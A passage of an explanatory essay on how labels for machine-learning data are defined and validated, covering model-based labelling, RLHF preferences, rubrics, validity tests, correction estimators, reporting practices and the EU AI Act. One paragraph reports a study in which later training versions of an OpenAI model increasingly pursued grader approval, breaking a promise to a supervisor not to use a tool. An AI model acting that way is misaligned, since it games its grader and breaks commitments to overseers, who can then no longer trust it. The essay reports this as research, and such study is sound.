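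The best models did about as well with ten example posts per category as with the detailed rules, while weaker models did better with the rules. Using examples with Gemini 3.5 cost 2.7 times as much as using rules, because the model had to process all the examples again for each new post.

Two models given the same full policy applied it differently. Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labelled the same posts "safe" and cited the exceptions. The policy contained both passages but did not make clear which took precedence. Two of the researchers judged such disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. More capable models would not have resolved these disagreements, because the researchers had no shared answer for a model to match. To resolve them, Bluesky would have to decide how much rudeness to allow.

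A single model can make such gaps harder to notice. Suppose a shop writes that its card reader works but its loyalty points don't. The policy counts lost sales as harm, and some customers may leave without buying. Two labellers might disagree about this message, which would lead the engineer to ask the manager. A single model will label the message, perhaps the same way as every other message of this kind, and nobody will notice that the policy is unclear.

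Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose running several models and having people review the texts on which they disagree. Finding unclear rules this way takes little effort, but agreement between models is weaker evidence that a rule is clear. Kohli's study showed that models' judgements are far from independent, so they may well share a reading that the manager would reject. The manager also needs to label some messages without seeing the models' answers, including messages on which the models agree, because even a well-written policy contains no information about whether it matches what the manager wants.

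### Preferences as labels

Developers train language models themselves on another kind of label, a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two papers from 2011 that independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons. Developers like this method because people can often recognise a good answer even though it would be hard to write a formula for one.

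The usual method first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The label here is "better", which is even vaguer than "urgent". The language model will learn whatever the labellers took it to mean.

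In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to write summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Labellers liked these summaries, which were easy to check, but the researchers suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described the earlier outcome as a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and the quality the labellers had judged. For the new project, they trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This is good evidence that the two groups had come to judge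 summaries in much the same way, though readers of the summaries might have wanted something else.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on data from about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They chose the contractors with a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers' own labels. They asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An answer that helped someone do something dangerous could therefore be labelled "better" in training and worse in the evaluation, without any contractor making a mistake. The researchers acknowledged that such a small group could not represent everyone who would use the model.

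### Principles and rubrics

Developers now write down more of what makes one answer better than another. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a written principle and asked which of two answers followed it better. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. OpenAI now trains its main reasoning models directly on the text of its safety policies.

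A rubric splits the judgement of which answer is better into separate criteria that a model can check. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training.

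Rubrics show why an answer scored well, but someone has to choose the points, and if they choose badly, a model could check every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer. Suppose a clinic reports a broken vaccine fridge to a company whose rubric gives a reply 5 points for telling the staff to move the vaccines, 3 for the technician's phone number and 3 for an apology. A reply with only the phone number and an apology scores 6, while one that only tells the staff to move the vaccines scores 5. The clinic that gets the higher-scoring reply may lose its vaccines while the staff wait for the technician.

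A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its automatic grader rewarded and what its users or developers wanted. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they claimed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless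 matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests. This is good evidence that the grader's influence grew during this run, but the models were not released, and the result may not hold for runs that include safety training. The result suggests that a gap between a rubric and its author's intention becomes more dangerous as training continues, because the model becomes more likely to do what the rubric rewards even where the author intended something else.

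### Criteria that change during grading

Writing a complete rubric in advance may be impossible. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks and compared the results with their own grades. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Some criteria made sense to them only after they had seen a certain kind of mistake. The researchers called this criteria drift. It closely resembles the concept evolution that Kulesza and colleagues had found among people labelling web pages.

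The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how often or how far it changes the results. Later work on model labelling has built revision into the procedure. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* revised its codebook over several rounds and settled the definitions before the model produced the final labels. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand and improve the codebook before any model labels the full collection.

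Both procedures guard against labelling messages under a policy written without reading any of them, a mistake that automation makes easy. If the manager writes such a policy, the engineer can label all 100,000 messages that afternoon, and neither will have seen the cases that would have changed the manager's mind. Reading 100 messages for an hour first would probably improve the labels more than using a better model would. Drift can continue after the policy is settled, because customers will report new kinds of problem.

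### Do capable models make labelling obsolete?

Much of the human work of labelling is disappearing. A project that once paid people for tens of thousands of labels may now need only a few hundred or a few thousand, mainly to test what a model does. Models may also become more accurate than any labeller on matters of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. When such a model's output differs from a radiologist's label, the label may be wrong.

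Models can write definitions too. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a person's short description, searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy. In several areas, models that used its drafts did about as well as models that used sections written by experts. This could save a small forum a lot of work. But the researchers needed labelled test sets to evaluate the drafts, and a web search can't establish whether a particular forum wants to allow crude jokes.

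A model could also take over the engineer's part in the negotiation. It could read all the messages, find the ones that the policy leaves unclear, and ask the manager about them. It might do this better than the engineer, who can read only a small sample. The manager would still have to decide, for example, whether a message from a shop that is losing sales deserves the same label as one from a care home for the elderly where the heating has failed, when the company has only one technician on call. A model that had read the manager's past emails might predict the answer correctly, but the company could check such predictions only by asking the manager about some of the cases, and the manager's answers would be labels.

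Cheap labelling also makes it easy to change a definition without telling anyone. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which is sensible. But if a company reports that violations fell by half, readers can't tell whether people behaved better or the policy became more lenient. If the company has kept the old policy, it can find out cheaply by having the same model apply both versions to the same sample.

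## How can one check that a label means what was agreed?

Suppose the manager and the engineer have agreed that a message is "urgent" if harm is likely before the end of the next working day, and 10,000 messages now have labels. To check whether the labels follow that agreement, they need evidence from outside the process that produced the labels, such as the manager's own reading of the messages, what happened to the customers afterwards, or a comparison with labels made under a different definition. A held-out test can't provide this evidence because its labels come from the same process as the training labels.

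### Six tests of validity

Researchers in psychology, education and political science have long had to show that an exam or questionnaire measures what it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach adapt these researchers' tests for software, and a label can pass one test but fail another.

| Test | Question | Result that would count against the "urgent" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look sensible at a glance? | Several of the first 20 "urgent" messages are about logos and newsletters |
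| Content | Do the labels cover everything in the definition? | Labellers never mark spoiled stock as urgent, although the definition includes it |
| Convergent | Do they agree with an independent measure of the same thing? | Technicians who rank the messages by likely harm place the "urgent" ones no higher than the rest |
| Discriminant | Are they distinct from things they should not measure? | The same fault is "urgent" in an angry message and "not urgent" in a polite one |
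| Predictive | Do they anticipate the events they should? | When a storm delays every reply by two days, "urgent" customers lose no more than others |
| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | Customers learn to exaggerate, and the technician on call drives out for trivial faults |

Face validity is quick to check, but passing is weak evidence. A health-care data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues compared how often a disease appeared in diagnostic codes with how common it was known to be. A large mismatch meant that an existing definition of the disease would not work on the new data. A match would have shown much less, since a bad definition can give the right number of patients while including the wrong people.

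Checking content validity usually requires someone who knows the subject. At a company that scored school essays, another participant printed out essays and asked colleagues who had been teachers why each one had received its label. A third participant wanted to detect pupils who used hints to get through an online lesson without thinking. Wrong answers alone could not identify these pupils, because a pupil can try hard and still be wrong, so the definition also had to include response times and the use of hints.

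For convergent validity, the comparison has to be independent. Two labellers who follow the same codebook may have a high kappa because they share its mistakes. The comparison measure also has to be reliable, as Li and colleagues point out, because random error weakens any correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variation that is not random error. If the technicians' rankings have a reliability of 0.5 and the labels 0.8, we shouldn't expect the observed correlation to exceed 0.63 even if both measure exactly the same thing, so a correlation of 0.5 would be quite good.

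Discriminant validity is often the most revealing test for a proxy. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study doubted that the length of a hospital visit measured how sick a patient was, because people also wait for hours when a department is crowded or short of staff. For the support messages, the engineer can write pairs of messages that describe the same fault, one politely and one angrily, mix them with real messages, and check whether the two get different labels.

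Li and colleagues ran a statistical version of this test on GoEmotions, a collection of short texts labelled by emotion. They trained a model to score each text for gratitude, then checked how well other features predicted the score. Length and punctuation explained about 2% of its variation, but topic explained 78%, which they took as a sign that the score was confounded with topic. The result does not establish this, because they computed "topic" from the words in each text, and words like "thanks" express gratitude. Even a perfect measure of gratitude might therefore fail the test. The test works only if the other features do not themselves capture what the label is meant to measure.

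Predictive validity is difficult to test when people act on the labels and prevent the harm. The engineer can instead look at messages that went unanswered by accident, as in the storm. Li and colleagues also suggest checking an outcome that the label should *not* predict. If the "urgent" label predicts late payment as strongly as it predicts losses, it may reflect which shops are struggling.

Consequential validity concerns what happens in use. The essay-scoring team had chosen its model by a standard measure of accuracy, but that model almost never gave the top mark, and some pupils rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get it. The team then switched to a measure that left pupils some chance of a perfect score.

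A correct label can still have bad consequences. The only technician could be overworked even if every message labelled "urgent" is urgent, and the remedy would be to hire another. But if customers respond by exaggerating their problems, their messages change, and a labelling rule that used to identify harm may stop doing so.

### A reference sample from the requester

The most direct check is for the manager to label some messages without seeing the existing labels. Suppose labellers have marked 500 of the 10,000 messages "urgent". A simple random sample of 200 would contain only about ten of these, so the engineer randomly draws 100 messages marked "urgent" and 100 of the others.

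| Existing label | Messages in total | Manager's sample | Manager says "urgent" | Implied number of urgent messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 500 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
| Not urgent | 9,500 | 100 | 5 | 475 |

Although the manager agrees with 185 of the 200 labels, more urgent messages seem to be labelled "not urgent" than "urgent", because 5% of the 9,500 messages in the "not urgent" group is 475. This estimate is rough. With five cases in 100, the true number could plausibly be from about 150 to 1,070. The engineer should therefore ask the manager to label more of the "not urgent" group before deciding how bad the problem is.

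The manager can also misread a message, so the two of them should discuss the 15 disagreements before changing any labels. If they revise the codebook as a result, they need a fresh sample to test the revision, for the same reason that a model builder does not test a classifier on its training data. Li and colleagues recommend agreeing on a few clear positives, clear negatives and borderline cases at the start. These examples help people find gaps in the definition, but they can't replace a random sample, because people tend to remember striking cases.

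### Labelling the same items again

One can ask labellers to relabel some messages after a delay, which can separate slips from settled views. This works best when the old messages are mixed with new ones and the earlier labels are hidden. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes relabelling as the standard way to measure a labeller's consistency, but notes that it takes time and money and can make labellers tired and careless. Relabelling may then make the original labels look less stable than they were.

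Many labellers are not very consistent. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, cite a study of 17 crowdsourced datasets labelled for positive and negative sentiment. None had a self-agreement score above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some scored below 0.5.

Raters can each be consistent without sharing a definition. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar the two responses in each pair were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again much later, in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Allowing a one-point change is lenient on a five-point scale, but each rater probably had a fairly settled idea of "similar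 meaning" that differed from other raters' ideas.

The manager's reference sample is more useful alongside such a test. If labellers often contradict themselves, their disagreements with the manager may be slips. If they are consistent but still differ from the manager, they are probably following a different rule.

### Sorting the errors

Reading the messages where a classifier disagrees with the label can expose problems in the labels as well as in the model. Sorting them by theme makes the causes easier to see, as Italian Wikipedia's patrollers found with the verb *ha*. In the GoEmotions test, one false alarm for gratitude was a sarcastic comment that thanked someone and called them ungrateful. Several such cases would suggest that the model had learned to spot polite words, and the engineer would know to look for more sarcasm in the training data.

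The themes also show who has to act. If the classifier misses faults in an unfamiliar kind of freezer, the engineer needs more examples. If labellers keep overlooking the last line of long messages, they need a better screen layout or more time. If the disputed messages all concern equipment a shop has bought but not yet installed, the codebook probably needs a new rule, which only the manager can supply.

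Reviewing only disagreements between the classifier and the labels misses every case in which the classifier has learned the labellers' mistake. The engineer should therefore also read some messages on which the two agree, particularly those with very high or very low scores.

### Training on two definitions

Sometimes two definitions are both reasonable. The manager might count lost sales as harm, or might reserve the technician for threats to people and stock. The engineer can label the data both ways, train a classifier on each set and compare the resulting decisions. The figures in this invented example are for an average week.

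| | Lost sales count as harm | Lost sales do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages from shops | 75 | 25 |
| Urgent messages from clinics | 45 | 45 |
| Busiest day | Monday | Monday |

The company can safely plan for a second technician on Mondays, because both definitions support it. It can't say whether shops or clinics have more emergencies until it decides whether lost sales matter. The company couldn't learn either of these things by comparing the two classifiers' test scores.

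Högberg and colleagues support such comparisons by citing Recht and colleagues' work on ImageNet, which found that sampling the images differently could alter models' accuracy considerably, even when the source and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Högberg's group acknowledges that building several sets of labels costs more, but argues that overestimating a model's performance also does harm.

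The extra work can be small. If labellers record which kind of harm they expect (to people, stock or sales), the engineer can derive both sets of labels from one round of labelling. The team should choose alternative definitions that the manager might adopt, and should do so before seeing the results, because a long enough search will find a definition under which almost any conclusion fails.

### Correcting an estimate with random samples

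Suppose a language model has labelled every message, people have checked some of its labels, and an expert has settled a few of those. The expert's labels are the best, but there are too few of them, and the model's labels may be biased. Chew and Williams developed a method for combining all three sets of labels. Earlier corrections of this type relied on the human labels being correct, so they passed on the labellers' mistakes.

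The method depends on random selection. People label a random sample of the messages, and an adjudicator labels a random part of that sample. For message $i$, the method computes

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\,(m_i - g_i) + \frac{R_i V_i}{\pi \rho}\,(a_i - m_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction based on the model's score and other recorded facts about the message. $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the message and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the chance that they did. $m_i$ is a better prediction that also uses the human labels. $V_i$ is 1 if the adjudicator saw the message, $\rho$ is the chance that the adjudicator saw a message that people had labelled, and $a_i$ is the adjudicator's label. Dividing by $\pi$ weights each sampled message to represent similar messages that nobody checked. The average of $\tilde{y}_i$ over all messages estimates the share that the adjudicator would call urgent.

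A simplified example uses the model's own label for $g_i$ and one labeller's answer for $m_i$, with $\pi$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 25%.

| | Model says urgent | Labeller says urgent | Adjudicator says urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 messages | 2,000 | | |
| Random sample of 1,000 | 200 | 150 | |
| Random 250 of that sample | 50 | 40 | 48 |

In a tenth of the messages, the labeller found 50 fewer urgent ones than the model did, so the estimate falls by 10 × 50 = 500. In a fortieth of the messages, the adjudicator found 8 more than the labeller did, so it rises by 40 × 8 = 320. The result is 2,000 − 500 + 320 = 1,820 urgent messages. Using only the labeller's corrections would have given 1,500.

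The correction applies to the total, or to comparisons between groups, but not to individual labels. In this example, a message that only the adjudicator called urgent gets a value of 40, which makes no sense as a label. An engineer who wants to know *which* messages are urgent still needs a good classifier.

Chew and Williams fit statistical models to supply $g_i$ and $m_i$, which makes the estimate steadier. They also let the adjudicator see disputed items more often than undisputed ones, and the formula adjusts for the difference. The adjudicator must still see some undisputed items, because two labellers can agree on a wrong answer. In the settings they studied, it worked well to have people label 10 to 20% of all items and an adjudicator review 10 to 25% of those. The project has to record the probabilities with which items were selected for labelling and for review, since the correction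 can't be calculated without them.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true relation between an item's characteristics and its label. They ran 1,000 simulations of 50,000 items at each of three levels of difficulty. The true effect was 1. Treating the model's labels, one labeller's labels or two labellers' majority vote as the truth gave estimates that were too low by 0.41 to 0.85 on average, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With the new method, 94 to 96% of the intervals contained it.

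Using only the adjudicated labels was about as trustworthy as including the other human labels too, so the benefit of including them was greater precision. Including them reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest setting, 10% in the realistic one and 1% in the hardest, where the labellers' answers were little help in predicting the adjudicator's.

A second test used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks. The researchers set aside some of the workers' labels to construct a "true" answer, then estimated how attacks differed between commenters who were logged in and those who were not. The simpler methods' estimates were off by about a quarter of the effect's size. The new method's estimates were almost exactly right on average, and their typical error was 15% smaller than when using the adjudicated labels alone.

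The result changed when the researchers defined the truth as the average share of workers who saw an attack in a comment, rather than as a yes-or-no verdict. A single worker's label then gave a nearly unbiased estimate, with a smaller typical error than the new method. This is because one person's answer is a fair sample of how people in general respond, even though it is a poor guide to the majority's verdict on a comment. Whether human labels need correcting therefore depends on what they are supposed to record.

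Chew and Williams acknowledge their method's main limit, which is that it recovers the labels the adjudication procedure would give every item but cannot guarantee that the procedure captures the construct the researchers intended. If the adjudicator calls a message urgent whenever the customer does, the method will accurately estimate how many customers say their problem is urgent, which may differ from how many problems are urgent. Even a modest bias can matter. When the simulated adjudicator mislabelled 5% of the items, and did so more often at high values of the characteristic under study, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 94% to 78%.

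### How often do papers report how they made their labels?

Outsiders can run few of these checks unless a project publishes its definition and procedure. Geiger led two reviews of what machine learning papers report. The 2020 review examined 164 papers about classifying Twitter posts, of which 74 had collected new human labels. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) sampled 200 papers from the sciences, social sciences and humanities, of which 45 had collected new human labels or appeared to have done so.

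| Papers with new human labels that reported... | 2020 review (74 papers) | 2021 review (45 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| who the labellers were | 76% | 58% |
| instructions with definitions or examples | 43% | 47% |
| training with feedback for labellers | 15% | 16% |
| that several people labelled the same items | 50% | 13% |
| a measure of agreement | 35% | 7% |
| a link to the labelled data | 11% | 11% |

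More than half of the papers in each review therefore gave readers no definition to compare with the labels. In the 2021 review, about two-thirds of the papers with new labels answered fewer than half of the reviewers' questions about labelling.

Researchers who don't report how they labelled their data may still have done it well, because in fields with well-established methods they may follow those methods without saying so. The reviewers also found the information hard to extract. In the 2021 study, all the labellers initially gave the same answer in only 48% of cases on average. They disagreed mostly because one of them had noticed a detail that others had missed. They discussed their disagreements and looked at the disputed papers again at least a month later, so the final figures are more trustworthy than the first answers. The papers in the 2021 sample date from 2013 to 2018, and reporting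 may have improved since.

Reporting who labelled the data is also a much lower standard than showing that the labels are valid. Li and colleagues looked for evidence of validity in 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways to measure social concepts in text.

| Type of evidence | Papers with none | Papers with partial evidence | Papers with full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | 13 | 3 | 1 |
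| Discriminant validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Convergent validity | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Consistent results | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Face or content validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Definition of the construct | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most of the papers showed that their measure gave consistent results, but none fully showed that it was distinct from things like topic and style. Li and colleagues selected papers they considered influential, so the counts can't be generalised to the whole field. Deciding whether evidence is partial or full also takes judgement, and they suggest that future reviews have independent raters code each paper twice. Their own GoEmotions example covered only stability and discriminant validity, because the other tests generally need another measure or a later outcome. The need for this additional data probably explains much of the pattern in the table.

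### Datasheets for datasets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which the dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, how they collected and labelled the data, and what it is unsuitable for. Other researchers have proposed similar documents, such as "data statements" and "nutrition labels".

Högberg and colleagues would add questions about the decisions behind the labels. A dataset's creators could say which other definitions they considered, how those might have changed the results, and what conditions a new project must meet before it reuses the labels. The mushroom dataset's compiler could have listed which of the "poisonous" mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so that later users could treat them separately.

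Geiger's reviews can't show whether datasheets have improved matters, since the sample in the 2021 review ends in the year datasheets were proposed. Högberg and colleagues, writing in 2026, still found no standard vocabulary for describing the limits of a set of labels. They also judged that the documentation of ImageNet's main version explains too little about its sources, classes and labellers for others to decide whether it suits their needs. That is only one dataset, but thousands of researchers have used it. Even with a complete datasheet, a reader still has to decide whether a label's definition fits the new purpose.

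### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some developers to consider these questions. Under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, must manage their training, validation and test data in ways appropriate to the system's purpose. This duty covers how they prepare the data, explicitly including annotation and labelling, and how they formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also assess whether the data are suitable, examine them for possible biases and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

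The clause about assumptions comes close to requiring a distinction between a construct and its operationalisation. A company that trains a hiring program on past decisions would have to say what "hired" is supposed to measure. If the company answers "suitability for the job", a regulator can ask how the company knows that the managers chose suitable people.

Article 10 does not prescribe a specific test of validity, a reference sample or a minimum level of agreement between labellers, and it does not require developers to publish their assumptions. Another part of the Act, which mentions datasheets, requires technical documentation of labelling procedures. This documentation is mainly for regulators, so outside researchers may never see it.

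These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.
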